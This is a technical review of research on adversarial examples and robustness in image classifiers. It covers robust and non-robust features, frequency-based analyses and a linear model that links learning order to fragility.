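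Ordinary training on the robust dataset gave a fair amount of robustness, though far less than adversarial training. The same procedure can therefore produce a fragile or a fairly robust network depending on the images, which is hard to explain if the architecture or training method alone causes the fragility. The non-robust dataset depends more on its starting point. When the group started from random noise instead of photographs, accuracy on ordinary images fell from 87.7% to 45.6% with the non-robust dataset, but by only about a percentage point with the robust one.

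### Learning from images with the wrong labels

In one experiment, the group chose a different target class t for every training image x with label y. They perturbed x, within an l2 bound of 0.5, until an ordinary network classified it as t, and then changed the label to t. To a person, the new training set looks like normal photographs with wrong labels.

In one version the target class was random. In the other it was always the next class in the list, so every cat was labelled "deer" and every dog "frog". New networks trained on these images still did well on the original test images with their correct labels.

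| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Nine groups of ImageNet classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Next class in the list | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would be 10% accurate on CIFAR-10. The ImageNet figures are harder to judge because 118 of the 203 classes that make up the nine groups are dog breeds.

The version with fixed targets gives the clearest argument. A training image labelled "frog" shows a dog and carries a perturbation towards "frog". A network can fit the label either by learning that things that look like dogs are "frogs" or by learning the pattern in the perturbation. A network that learned the first rule would label an unaltered photograph of a frog "horse", the next class after frog, and would always be wrong on such photographs. A network can get them right only if the pattern it learned from the perturbations also occurs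 in ordinary frogs. If the perturbations had merely exploited quirks of the original network, accuracy on unaltered photographs would have been close to zero.

This would also explain why a perturbation made for one network often fools another. Two networks trained on similar photographs learn similar fragile features, so altering those features affects both. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the relabelled images. The architectures that learned more from these images were also fooled more often by perturbations made for the original ResNet-50.

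### What a severe filter leaves

These experiments don't identify the fragile features. Yin and colleagues thought these features were probably related to the fine detail that their high-pass filter had isolated. Classifiers given only that detail got more than half of ImageNet right, though it is so faint that the group had to rescale the pixel values to make it visible in print. In the opposite test, a network trained and tested on images reduced to coarse blobs of colour still got more than 30% right, compared with 0.1% for guessing among the 1,000 classes.

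Both ends of the spectrum therefore contain information about the label. But these networks had nothing else to work with, so their accuracy does not reveal which frequencies a network uses when it has the whole image. To investigate this, the group introduced the Fourier heat map. They took one wave at a time, scaled it to a fixed strength v, and added it to test images:

$$\tilde x=x\pm v\,U_{i,j}$$

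Here $U_{i,j}$ is the wave at position (i, j) in the spectrum, with an l2 norm of 1, and the sign is random. The colour of the map at (i, j) shows the error rate on the altered images, with the lowest frequencies in the centre. These waves are easy to see. On CIFAR-10 the group used v = 4, which changes a typical pixel by an eighth of the brightness range.

An ordinary network made many errors when a wave was added to its input images, except at the lowest frequencies. Adversarial training and training on images with Gaussian noise both greatly reduced the errors at high frequencies but slightly increased them at the lowest ones. On ImageNet, some individual waves with a norm of 24 reduced an ordinary network's accuracy to below 10%, although people could still recognise the objects.

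A heat map measures the harm from a wave that the network has not seen in training. This is related to, but not the same as, how much the network relies on the wave's frequency. A photograph has little power at high frequencies, so a wave of fixed strength disturbs it far more there than at low frequencies.

### A trade-off between kinds of damage

The heat maps helped to explain puzzling results from *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019), which had tested networks on CIFAR-10-C, a set of test images with 15 kinds of damage at five levels of severity. Adversarial training helped against noise and many kinds of blur, but at the most severe level it lowered accuracy from 85.66% to 55.29% on images with reduced contrast and from 76.58% to 44.17% on images with fog. Training with Gaussian noise lowered accuracy further, to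 19.36% for contrast and 38.01% for fog.

Yin and colleagues proposed that spatial frequency was the cause. Gaussian noise hides the fine detail of a photograph first, so a network trained with it learns to ignore that detail and rely on coarse content, which fog and low contrast damage. Their results, averaged over the five severities, fit this account. AutoAugment, in the last column, trains on a varied mixture of image transformations. The group removed its brightness and contrast changes so that it would have no unfair advantage.

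| | Ordinary | Gaussian noise | Adversarial | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged images | 96.3% | 93.7% | 87.3% | 96.9% |
| Shot noise (camera grain) | 67.7% | 92.3% | 82.8% | 78.3% |
| Glass blur | 56.8% | 80.5% | 80.2% | 76.2% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 71.9% | 72.6% | 94.6% |
| Contrast | 82.3% | 57.0% | 77.0% | 95.3% |
| Average of 15 kinds of damage | 77.3% | 82.9% | 81.0% | 86.1% |

The adversarially trained network scored 17 points lower than the ordinary one in fog, but it also scored 9 points lower on undamaged images, so fog accounts for about half of the gap. The gap on contrast depends on which study's ordinary network is used for comparison. The adversarially trained networks averaged 77.0% in both studies, but the ordinary network of Ford and colleagues averaged 92.2%, 10 points more than that of Yin and colleagues.

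Filtering the input images gave more direct support. Applying a mild high-pass filter to ImageNet images in both training and testing raised accuracy on foggy images from 57.2% to 64.6% and on images with altered contrast from 44.5% to 49.1%, but lowered it on images with Gaussian noise from 44.9% to 39.8%. A low-pass filter had the opposite effect on all three.

Training on noise with the same spectrum as fog did not protect a network against fog, which suggests that frequency is not the whole explanation. Yin and colleagues measured the typical strength of the fog at each frequency, generated random noise to match, and added it to the training images. The heat map showed that the network had become less sensitive to low-frequency waves, as intended, but its accuracy in fog fell at every severity, from 96.1% to 90.9% at the mildest and from 74.3% to 46.3% at the worst.

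They suggest this happened because networks can ignore high frequencies with little loss of accuracy but can't do the same with low ones, which contain most of the image. Phase may also matter, because the noise matched the average strength of each wave in fog but not how the waves line up. The frequency account worked well for noise and blur but failed when the group used it to design a remedy for fog.

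The AutoAugment results show that the trade-off is not inevitable. In *Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation*, Gontijo Lopes, Yin and colleagues (2019) added noise only inside a randomly placed square of each image. On CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy on undamaged images from 96.2% to 96.6%, whereas noise over the whole image lowered it to 94.1%. Patch noise also reduced errors on damaged images by about 20% relative to ordinary training, compared with 11% for noise over the whole image. On high-passed images, the network trained with patches performed about as well as an ordinary network, while the one trained with noise everywhere did much worse because it had learned to discard useful fine detail.

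### Splitting images at a radius

In *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019) looked for the same effect in individual images. They split each image into two parts using a circle of radius r around the centre of its spectrum. The waves inside the circle form the low-frequency part, and the rest form the high-frequency part.

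With r = 12 on CIFAR-10, the low-frequency part looks almost identical to the original photograph, while the high-frequency part is barely visible. The group shows eight test images for which an 18-layer ResNet classified both the original and the high-frequency part alone correctly, but misclassified the low-frequency part. The group chose these eight as illustrations, so they show that this can happen but not how often.

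From such cases, Wang and colleagues derive a conflict between accuracy and robustness. If people's answers depend only on the low-frequency part of an image, and a network classifies the original correctly but the low-frequency part incorrectly, then the network fails under any attack strong enough to remove the high-frequency part. The logic is sound, but the attack must be large. For an ideal 1/f² image whose pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.2, removing everything beyond radius 12 changes the image by about 3.8 in l2 norm. Ilyas and colleagues needed a change of only 0.5 to reduce an ordinary network's accuracy to zero.

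Wang and colleagues then trained networks on one part only and tested them on ordinary, unfiltered images.

| Radius | Trained on the low-frequency part | Trained on the high-frequency part |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 61.7% | 20.0% |
| 8 | 71.5% | 9.2% |
| 12 | 75.2% | 10.0% |
| 16 | 77.1% | 12.8% |

Guessing scores 10%, so at radii above 4 the networks trained on high frequencies had learned almost nothing that worked on ordinary images, although they fitted their own training images with 94% to 99% accuracy. Even the 20.0% at radius 4 does not come from invisible detail alone, because the "high-frequency" part there includes everything finer than four cycles per image, which accounts for nearly half the variance of an ideal 1/f² image of this size.

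This result is compatible with that of Yin and colleagues, whose high-pass networks got more than half of ImageNet right, because the two groups used different test images. Yin and colleagues filtered the test images in the same way as the training images, which tested whether fine detail contains enough information to identify the object. Wang and colleagues put the coarse content back for the test, so they measured whether a rule learned from fine detail still works when coarse content is present.

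A network could learn useful fine detail from high-passed images and still do poorly on ordinary ones, so the table does not show that fine detail is uninformative. The network starts from random weights, and training on high-passed images does little to control its response to coarse waves, which never appear in them. These waves are the strongest part of an ordinary photograph, so the response to them can swamp what the network has learned. Wang and colleagues also stretched the filtered images to the usual range of pixel values, which made the fine detail stronger in training than in the test. Networks trained on low frequencies face a much easier test, because ordinary images only add weak fine detail to the coarse patterns they were trained on.

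### Why networks learn fine detail at all

Wang and colleagues also tracked what networks learn first. After one epoch, a single pass through the training images, an ordinary network correctly classified about 40% of those images when shown only their low-frequency part at radius 4. A network trained on randomly shuffled labels took three times as many epochs to reach a similar training accuracy and barely learned to classify the low-frequency images. They concluded that networks learn coarse content first because people used it to label the images, so learning it reduces the loss fastest. This explanation relies on the data, unlike spectral bias, which concerns the function the network learns and would apply to any labels.

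Wang and colleagues hypothesise that batch normalisation helps networks pick up fine detail later in training. This common component rescales the output of each filter in a network so that it has a mean of zero and a fixed variance over every batch of training images. A filter that responds to fine detail has a weak output, so a network may be slow to use it. Giving every output the same variance raises the weak signals to the level of the strong ones. According to them, this is one reason why batch normalisation speeds up training.

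If so, batch normalisation should help less when there is no fine detail to amplify. The group trained networks on low-frequency images only. Batch normalisation still sped up training, but least at radius 4, and it did not always improve accuracy. In ordinary training, networks with batch normalisation also responded more to the high-frequency parts of images. The evidence fits the hypothesis but is indirect, because the group did not measure the strength of individual signals inside the network.

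Reducing a network's response to fine detail improved its robustness only slightly. Wang and colleagues blended neighbouring weights in the first layer's filters, which makes the filters respond less to high frequencies. Under the standard attack with an l∞ bound of 0.03, this raised accuracy from 0.3% to 8.6%, but accuracy on clean images fell from 85.6% to 63.1%. Adversarial training reached 40.3% under attack and 70.7% on clean images. How much adversarial perturbations depend on high frequencies varies with the dataset.

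### Real patterns or artefacts

In August 2019 the online journal *Distill* published comments on the work of Ilyas and colleagues, with replies from the group. The commentators asked what the networks had learned from the wrongly labelled images, but none disputed the accuracy figures.

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, got a similar result without perturbations. Wallace trained a network on CIFAR-10 for only two epochs and kept just the 18,768 training images that it misclassified, with its wrong answers as labels. A new network trained on these images reached 49.7% accuracy on the original test set. Wallace concluded that both experiments are a kind of distillation, in which a new network recovers what an older one has learned. In this experiment, the labels passed on the information, because the first network's mistakes followed a pattern. For example, a network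 that has linked green backgrounds with frogs will label a horse on grass as a frog, and a new network can learn the link from that label.

In the experiment with fixed targets, the new label depended only on the true class, so the older network could influence the new one only through the perturbations. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accepted the word "distillation" but replied that it supports their view, because the new network can recover something useful only if the older network's features were useful to begin with.

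The version with random targets turned out to be weaker evidence. A perturbation can also push a robust feature slightly towards the target. When the labels are random, even this slight push is informative, because the feature's original value has no correlation with them. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) measured the effect with ten provably robust linear features. A classifier trained on only these features of the random-target images scored 23.5% on the CIFAR-10 test set. (Goh compares this with a total of 88%, but that is the ImageNet figure, and the CIFAR-10 total is 63.3%.) With fixed targets the same method scored 6.8%, worse than guessing, because the robust features there are associated with the wrong class. The objection therefore doesn't apply to the 43.7% result.

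Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that perturbations need not contain any useful pattern. Nakkiran trained ten extra networks $f_i$ and looked for perturbations that would push the target network f towards class t while the ten others kept the correct answer y:

$$\min_{\delta}\ L\big(f,x+\delta,t\big)+\frac1{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}L\big(f_i,x+\delta,y\big)$$

The table compares these perturbations with those from the standard attack. The last two columns give the results of repeating the experiment with fixed targets.

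| Attack | Fools the target network | Fools a new network | Relabelled training: accuracy on true labels | Relabelled training: accuracy on shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, l∞ | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, l∞ | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Standard, l2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, l2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Nakkiran's perturbations fooled the target network almost every time but hardly ever fooled another network. A new network trained on the perturbed images learned the visible rule of labeling dogs as "frogs" and almost nothing about real frogs. This result also counters the broadest version of Wallace's argument. The labels on these images matched the target network's predictions too, yet the new network did not recover what the target network had learned.

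Engstrom and colleagues, from the original group, maintain that networks trained with fixed targets preferred the fragile features to the robust ones. Nakkiran's results support this for the standard l2 attack but not for the standard l∞ attack, where the visible rule scored higher, at 40.4% against 23.7%. A network's preference evidently depends on the method used to make the perturbations.

Nakkiran also built a dataset with no fragile features. Its images are entirely black or entirely white apart from a little pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple linear classifier can withstand very large perturbations on this dataset. But when Nakkiran trained a ResNet on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, a change of 0.01 per pixel could reverse almost any of its answers. A network stopped after one epoch was robust. As in the experiments with noisy digits,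 the network learned the slowly varying rule first, and then its function changed sharply to fit the wrong labels.

Engstrom and colleagues accepted all of this. They had meant to claim only that many perturbations use predictive features, so repairing a network's flaws will not be enough to make it robust. They also conceded a gap in their definitions. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, pointed out that adding a fragile, useless function to a robust, useful one produces a feature that counts as useful and non-robust, even though the fragile part predicts nothing. Such features cannot explain the result of the experiment with fixed targets, because an attack would alter only the useless part and leave the useful part attached to the wrong label.

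Predictive success may not be enough to show that a pattern is real. In *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning* (2020), the philosopher Cameron Buckner asks whether the features that networks find are suitable objects for science or artefacts of how networks process images. Lens flare is an example of an artefact that carries information. The bright spots in a photograph do not exist in the scene, but they indicate where the sun was. They would look different through another lens, so a natural test for artefacts is to change the instrument and see what remains.

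Ilyas and colleagues had found that the features still worked when they changed the architecture. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested what happened when they changed the method of learning. They built robust and non-robust datasets by the same procedure and trained networks on them in four ways. One was ordinary training with labels. The other three used no labels and trained networks to match altered copies of an image, fill in missing patches, or remove noise. They then fitted a simple linear classifier to each network's outputs and divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method achieved with the original images.

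On CIFAR-10, the lowest of the four ratios was 0.791 for the robust dataset and 0.307 for the non-robust one. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, the non-robust dataset scored 0.645 with ordinary training but 0.074 when the network learned by matching altered copies. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that suit one method of learning, not real features of the images. They also found that perturbations made for networks trained by one method rarely fooled networks trained by another.

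The poor transfer is an important finding, but it may have a simpler explanation. A method without labels learns whatever is prominent in the images. In a non-robust dataset, the prominent content is the starting image or noise, which is unrelated to the label, and the predictive pattern is faint. A network trained to fill in missing patches gains little from representing such a pattern, even if the pattern is real. The experiment shows that networks need labels to pick out these features, at least in images built this way. It shows that the features are unreal only if one accepts the group's premise that a truly useful feature must work for every method. The group's robust features fail a similar test, since networks trained on the robust dataset without labels were hardly robust.

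*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (January 2026) continued the argument. It accepts that networks can learn from non-robust features alone, but separates perturbations that add or remove features of the data from those that exploit a weakness in one particular set of weights, as Nakkiran's did. The paper calls the second kind "adversarial bugs".

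## 2020–2026: how natural image spectra link learning order to fragility

Gradient descent learns slowly varying functions first, yet trained classifiers depend on faint detail that a small perturbation can reverse. Both facts appear in the simplest classifier, a weighted sum of pixel values. Like the checkerboard detector, a weighted sum varies slowly whichever pixels have the largest weights, so spectral bias alone doesn't explain why it learns coarse detail before fine. That order comes from how much photographs vary at each spatial frequency.

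### Variance sets the speed of learning

Let the classifier's score be **w**·**x**, and train it to match labels y of +1 or −1 by minimising half the average squared error. For inputs that average zero, one step of gradient descent changes the weights by

$$\Delta\mathbf w=-\eta\,(\Sigma\mathbf w-\mathbf c),\qquad \Sigma=\mathbb E[\mathbf x\mathbf x^\top],\quad \mathbf c=\mathbb E[y\,\mathbf x]$$

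Σ is the covariance matrix of the pixels, and **c** measures how strongly each pixel goes with the label. The eigenvectors of Σ are the principal components of the images, and along them each weight trains independently of the others. If the images have variance $d_i$ along component i and the weights start at zero, then after t steps

$$w_i(t)=\frac{c_i}{d_i}\Big[1-(1-\eta d_i)^t\Big]$$

The bracket rises from 0 to 1 at a speed that depends on the variance, not on the labels. The fraction in front is the final weight, with the variance in its denominator. A component with little variance is therefore learned slowly, but it ends up with a large weight if it predicts the label well.

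The principal components of photographs are roughly waves. This is because objects can appear anywhere in the frame, so the covariance of two pixels depends mainly on their separation, and waves are the eigenvectors of any such covariance matrix. The variance along a wave is its power, which falls with frequency as 1/f². The weight for a typical wave in the top octave of a 224-pixel image therefore takes about a thousand times as long to learn as the weight for one in the bottom octave. If both waves predict the label equally well, the finer one ends up with a weight about 32 times as large.

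Hacohen and Weinshall (2021), in *Principal Components Bias in Over-parameterized Linear Models*, extended this result to deep linear networks, which stack several layers of weighted sums with no activation function between them. They proved that, early in training, a network with L sufficiently wide layers learns every component L times as fast as a single layer would, so the order stays the same. They then trained ten five-layer linear networks to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10. The weights along the largest components reached their best values first, and the best values were often larger along the smaller components.

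### A coarse cue and a fine cue

A case with two inputs shows the effect on accuracy and robustness. Let the label y be +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let

$$x_{\text{coarse}}=10\,(y+n_1),\qquad x_{\text{fine}}=0.1\,(y+n_2)$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are independent Gaussian noises with variance 1. The two cues are equally informative, and a classifier that uses either one alone is right 84.1% of the time. The least-squares weights for both together are

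$$\Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}200&1\\1&0.02\end{pmatrix},\quad \mathbf c=\begin{pmatrix}10\\0.1\end{pmatrix},\quad \mathbf w=\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf c=\begin{pmatrix}1/30\\10/3\end{pmatrix}$$

The fine cue is a hundred times weaker, so it gets a hundred times the weight, and both cues contribute equally to the score. The noise in the two cues partly cancels, which raises accuracy to 92.1%.

The large weight makes the classifier fragile. An average example with label +1 has a coarse input of 10, so an attacker has to move it by 10 to flip a classifier that uses only the coarse cue. With both cues, the average score is 2/3, and a change of length 1 along **w** moves the score by 10/3, so a change of length 0.2 is enough. An attacker limited to changes of that length reduces the accuracy of the classifier with both cues from 92.1% to 50%, but reduces that of the coarse classifier only from 84.1% to 83.6%.

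The eigenvalues of Σ are about 200 and 0.015, so the fine cue takes about 13,000 times as long to learn as the coarse cue. With a learning rate of 0.005, the classifier learns the coarse cue in one step.

| Steps | Share of the fine cue learned | Accuracy | Change that flips an average example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | almost none | 84.1% | 10 |
| 1,400 | 10% | 85.7% | 1.5 |
| 9,200 | 50% | 90.3% | 0.35 |
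| 31,000 | 90% | 92.1% | 0.22 |

This resolves the puzzle for linear classifiers. The classifier learns the coarse cue first because photographs vary most at coarse scales, and later adds the fine cue because it still lowers the loss. The fine cue's low variance both delays its learning and forces its weight to be large. The Gaussian example of Ilyas and colleagues had the same trade-off between accuracy and robustness but left out how long each cue takes to learn.

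The classifier loses most of its robustness before it gains most of its accuracy. After 1,400 steps it has gained only a fifth of the extra accuracy, but the size of the change needed to flip an average example has already fallen by 85%. Training would have to stop very early to preserve most of the robustness.

A faint input can also cause fragility without being predictive. If the second input is pure noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and there are only 100 training examples, the noise will correlate slightly with the labels by chance. Least squares will typically give it a weight of about 0.7, positive or negative. A change of about 0.7, rather than 10, is then enough to flip the prediction for an average example. With 10,000 examples, the chance weight shrinks to about 0.07. Low variance can therefore produce both predictive but fragile features and the useless quirks that Nakkiran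 called bugs.

### What rescaling the inputs changes

Multiplying the fine input by 100 makes the two cues equally strong. The eigenvalues become 300 and 100, so the slower pattern takes three times as long to learn as the faster one, instead of 13,000 times. But the finished classifier classifies every image as before. Its weight on the rescaled input is 1/30, which is equivalent to a weight of 10/3 on the original input. A change of 0.2 to the original inputs still flips the classification of an average example.

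"Fragile" here means fragile to changes measured in pixel values. If the attacker's limit applied to the rescaled inputs instead, flipping the classification of an average example would take a change of 14.

Hacohen and Weinshall whitened their images by rescaling every principal component to the same variance. Their linear networks then learned all components at the same speed. Batch normalisation may have a similar but milder effect inside a network.

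Rescaling can change the finished classifier if something besides the training loss helps determine the weights, such as weight decay, a common penalty on large weights. If the penalty is κ/2 times the squared length of **w**, the final weight along a component is $c_i/(d_i+\kappa)$. In the original example, κ = 0.15 reduces the weight along the low-variance component to about a tenth but hardly affects the other weight. After rescaling, the same penalty affects neither weight.

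The optimiser also matters when many settings of the weights fit the data equally well. Adam and the similar method RMSProp give weights with weak gradients relatively large steps. *Understanding the robustness difference between stochastic gradient descent and adaptive gradient methods* (Ma, Pan and Farahmand, 2023) compared both with plain stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from a few training images at a time. Across seven datasets, the three methods gave similar accuracy on clean images, but networks trained with plain stochastic gradient descent were clearly more robust to Gaussian noise and to adversarial perturbations under both norms.

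Ma and colleagues trace the difference to "irrelevant" frequencies, which they could remove from the training images with almost no loss of accuracy. Training does little to control how a network responds to them, and networks trained with Adam or RMSProp were more sensitive to changes in them. In the extreme case of the linear formula, where the images have no variance along a direction, plain gradient descent leaves the weight there at its starting value. *Adaptive versus Standard Descent Methods and Robustness Against Adversarial Examples* (2019) proves for one constructed linear problem that adaptive methods reach a less robust solution under both norms. The two-cue example has only one best solution, so any optimiser that finishes training on it produces the same fragility.

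### The linear explanation of adversarial examples

In 2014 many researchers suspected that adversarial examples came from the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that linear behaviour is enough when there are many inputs. Suppose an attacker may change each pixel by at most ε. The best attack on a linear score changes every pixel by the full ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight. The score then moves by

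$$\varepsilon\sum_{i=1}^n|w_i|=\varepsilon m n$$

where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs. The l∞ norm of the perturbation stays at ε however large n is, but the effect on the score grows with n. They compared this to "accidental steganography", because a linear model responds to whatever lines up with its weights, even when other signals in the image are much stronger. The fine cue is a signal of this kind.

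They tested the idea on a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% error. With ε = 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, the attack raised the error to 99%, although the digits stayed readable. For a deep network, they used the signs of the loss gradient at the image instead of the signs of the weights. This is the "fast gradient sign method". With ε = 0.1, this single step raised the error rate of a convolutional network on preprocessed CIFAR-10 images to 87%.

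*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) corrects the dimension argument. It points out that networks with more inputs typically have smaller weights, by a factor of √n, so the effect of the attack on a unit grows as √n, not as n.

More pixels make a classifier easier to attack mainly because they add fine patterns along which photographs hardly differ. A classifier of average brightness gives each of n pixels a weight of 1/n, so the attack moves its score by exactly ε at any resolution. Photographs differ in average brightness by much more than ε, so this classifier is robust even with a million pixels. The same attack moves the output of the checkerboard detector by 224ε, while photographs barely vary along that pattern.

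*Built-in Vulnerabilities to Imperceptible Adversarial Perturbations* (2018) similarly finds that low-variance principal components are enough to make adversarial vulnerability possible, and that their share grows with image resolution. But its experiments used models for MNIST, house numbers and CIFAR-10 with vulnerabilities deliberately inserted along these components, so they don't show whether ordinary training produces such vulnerabilities.

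*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) described the linear explanation as generally accepted but proposed the tilt of the class boundary as an alternative. In the two-cue example, adding the fine cue turns the boundary by 89.4 degrees, so it runs almost parallel to the direction in which the data vary most. The data points are spread widely along the boundary but lie very close to it.

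For a linear classifier, an attacker with an l2 limit of ε can flip an input exactly when ε‖**w**‖ is at least |**w**·**x**|. If the inputs are Gaussian with mean zero, the share that the attacker can flip is

$$2\Phi\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon\,\|\mathbf w\|}{\sqrt{\mathbf w^\top\Sigma\,\mathbf w}}\right)-1$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Weight along a low-variance direction adds fully to the numerator but hardly at all to the denominator.

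One objection is that an attack might change the true class as well as the classifier's answer. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro, 2025) gives the same formula for attacks that leave the true score unchanged, but replaces ‖**w**‖ with the length of the component of **w** perpendicular to the true weights. If people judge the two-cue examples by the coarse cue alone, this restriction barely hinders the attacker, because nearly all the classifier's weight is on the fine cue.

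### Principal components in trained networks

Nonlinear networks also learn the principal components in order, though mainly early in training. Hacohen and Weinshall trained 100 convolutional networks on five classes of small mammals and tested them throughout training on images rebuilt from only the leading components. Accuracy peaked after a few epochs and then fell on images rebuilt from 1 or 10 components, but kept rising on those rebuilt from 100 or 1,000. This suggests that the networks relied on the largest components early and added others later.

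They also recorded when networks learned to classify each image. The learning order in linear networks correlated at 0.85 with the order in convolutional networks. Whitening CIFAR-10 roughly halved the agreement between two sets of 19-layer convolutional networks on the order in which they learned the earliest fifth of the images. It reduced agreement much less across all the images, so variance explains only part of the order.

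*Correlation flow governs learning at criticality*, from August 2026, reaches a similar conclusion about very wide and very deep networks from the neural tangent kernel. In the limit of infinite width and then infinite depth, with the initial weights at a critical scale, the kernel becomes proportional to the similarity between the network's outputs for two inputs. If the inputs are not too large, this similarity is close to that of the inputs themselves:

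$$K(x,x')\ \propto\ \frac{x\cdot x'}{\|x\|\,\|x'\|}$$

This is the kernel of a linear model on images scaled to the same length. Its leading eigenvectors are therefore the principal modes of the scaled dataset, and the network learns those first. On this account, a preference for low frequencies comes from the data or the input features.

The result covers fully connected networks with a fixed kernel and smooth, bounded activation functions, which excludes ReLUs. Most of its numerical tests used sine activations and artificial data rather than photographs. Networks in this regime behave almost like linear models, which makes it less surprising that deep ones match the linear formula.

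The formula predicts that the most fragile directions at any given moment are neither the largest components nor the smallest. Suppose all components predict the label equally well, so that $c_i$ is proportional to $\sqrt{d_i}$. For small steps, the weights after t steps are then proportional to

$$\frac{1-e^{-\eta d_i t}}{\sqrt{d_i}}$$

The learned weight is largest for components whose variance $d_i$ is about 1.26/(ηt). Components with more variance need less weight, and those with less variance have not been trained long enough to reach the weight they need. As training continues, the peak moves towards components with less variance.

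Evidence from real networks fits this prediction. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) found that adversarial perturbations mostly lie outside the high-variance directions, and that the middle components individually contribute the most. Hacohen and Weinshall approximated convolutional networks with linear ones and found that the weights along many of the smallest components hardly changed during training. Neither study tests the formula directly, and the smallest components may simply predict the label less well.

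### Measuring function frequency in image classifiers

A linear model cannot show how a classifier's function frequency changes, because its function is always a straight slope. Fridovich-Keil, Raphael Gontijo-Lopes and Rebecca Roelofs developed two ways to measure function frequency in practical image classifiers. They used both on six convolutional networks for CIFAR-10, and the second also on ten networks for ImageNet, including transformers.

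The first method extends the label-noise test of Rahaman and colleagues to many classes. It takes some probability away from the correct class and spreads it over all M classes, by an amount that depends on the image:

$$\bar y=(1-S)\,y+\frac{S}{M},\qquad S(x)=\alpha\Big[1+\sin\big(2\pi f(\|x\|-\mu)\big)\Big]$$

Here μ is the average norm of the images, and f sets the function frequency of the noise. The group trained a network on these labels and compared its validation loss on clean labels with its loss on labels altered in the same way. The difference measures how far the network has fitted the noise. All six networks fitted low-frequency noise almost immediately but had not fitted noise of high enough frequency after 250 epochs. Wider networks learned high frequencies more readily, and stronger weight decay delayed the learning of these frequencies.

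The second method keeps the labels unchanged and gradually blends one validation image into another, usually in 50 to 100 steps. It then takes the Fourier transform of the class probabilities across those steps. The group used 200 image pairs from within each CIFAR-10 class and 200 for each of the 45 combinations of two different classes.

During training on CIFAR-10, the function's frequency rose between images of different classes but fell between images of the same class. The gap was wider in more accurate networks, whether their accuracy came from a better architecture, more data or stronger augmentation. On ImageNet, the gap also widened during training, but frequency within classes sometimes rose too. ResNet-50's function had a higher frequency within diverse classes than within uniform ones.

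These measurements are coarse. They cover only straight lines through pixel space, and a half-and-half blend of two photographs is not a natural image.

The group also used the first method to connect the two kinds of frequency. In S, they replaced the image's norm with its component along a single diagonal wave, which let them set the function frequency and the spatial frequency separately. For a given function frequency, the CIFAR-10 networks most readily fitted noise along waves of low but nonzero spatial frequency.

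This agrees with the linear formula, but the group does not settle on a cause. The power spectrum of the images, the density of training examples and the convolutional design could each contribute. Part of the effect may also come from the test itself, because photographs differ so little along a fine wave that the added noise would hardly change from one image to the next at the function frequency used.

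### Signal and noise by frequency band

A weak signal is fragile only if disturbances at the same frequency are comparatively strong. Luo and colleagues measured the ratio of image power to disturbance power for four kinds of corruption and four adversarial attacks. The ratio fell with frequency roughly as a power law for both the noise and the attacks.

The decline comes largely from the images' own power spectra. The perturbations were large, with a tenth of the image's energy and therefore an l2 norm almost a third of the image's. The result may not apply to the much smaller perturbations used in most adversarial tests.

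In a second experiment, the group trained an 18-layer ResNet on images from STL-10, a ten-class set of photographs, in which only one frequency band matched the label. They filled the other band with content from randomly chosen training images, so these networks saw every frequency during training, unlike those that Wang and colleagues trained on filtered images. Whichever band matched the label, the networks reached high accuracy on their training images. The high-frequency network did poorly on new images, and the low-frequency network did better both on new images and under Gaussian noise. Luo and colleagues conclude that low frequencies are more robust but cannot give high accuracy on their own. In terms of the two-cue example, the fine cue in these photographs seems to be less reliable as well as weaker.

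### Where the linear picture stops holding

Hacohen and Weinshall report that convolutional networks match the accuracy of linear ones within an epoch or two at normal learning rates, so most of their training happens beyond what a linear classifier can do. They also tested whether spectral bias explains the order in which networks learn images, using the share of an image's nearest neighbours that belong to its class as a sign of a slowly varying function. This share correlated only weakly with the learning order when they measured distances in pixel space, and not at all on a 20-class subset of ImageNet. The correlation was strong when they measured distances between the trained network's own features.

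The linear explanation of attacks also assumes that a network is nearly linear around each image. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this by finding every linear piece of a ReLU network between an image and its adversarial version. It found many pieces, and the fast gradient sign direction crossed significantly more of them than random directions did. The paper concludes that this falsifies the assumption, but crossing many pieces does not imply strong curvature, because the slope may change only slightly at each crossing. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* found that a network's average gradient norm is closely related to its vulnerability, which suggests that the slope at the image still accounts for much of the effect.

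Linear classifiers also cannot recognise texture the way real networks do. When a textured object shifts sideways, its waves change phase. If the object is equally likely to be anywhere, each wave averages to zero over the class, so $c_i$ is zero and a linear classifier gives that wave no weight. A network that recognises the texture has to measure a wave's strength whatever its phase, for example by squaring the network's response to the wave.

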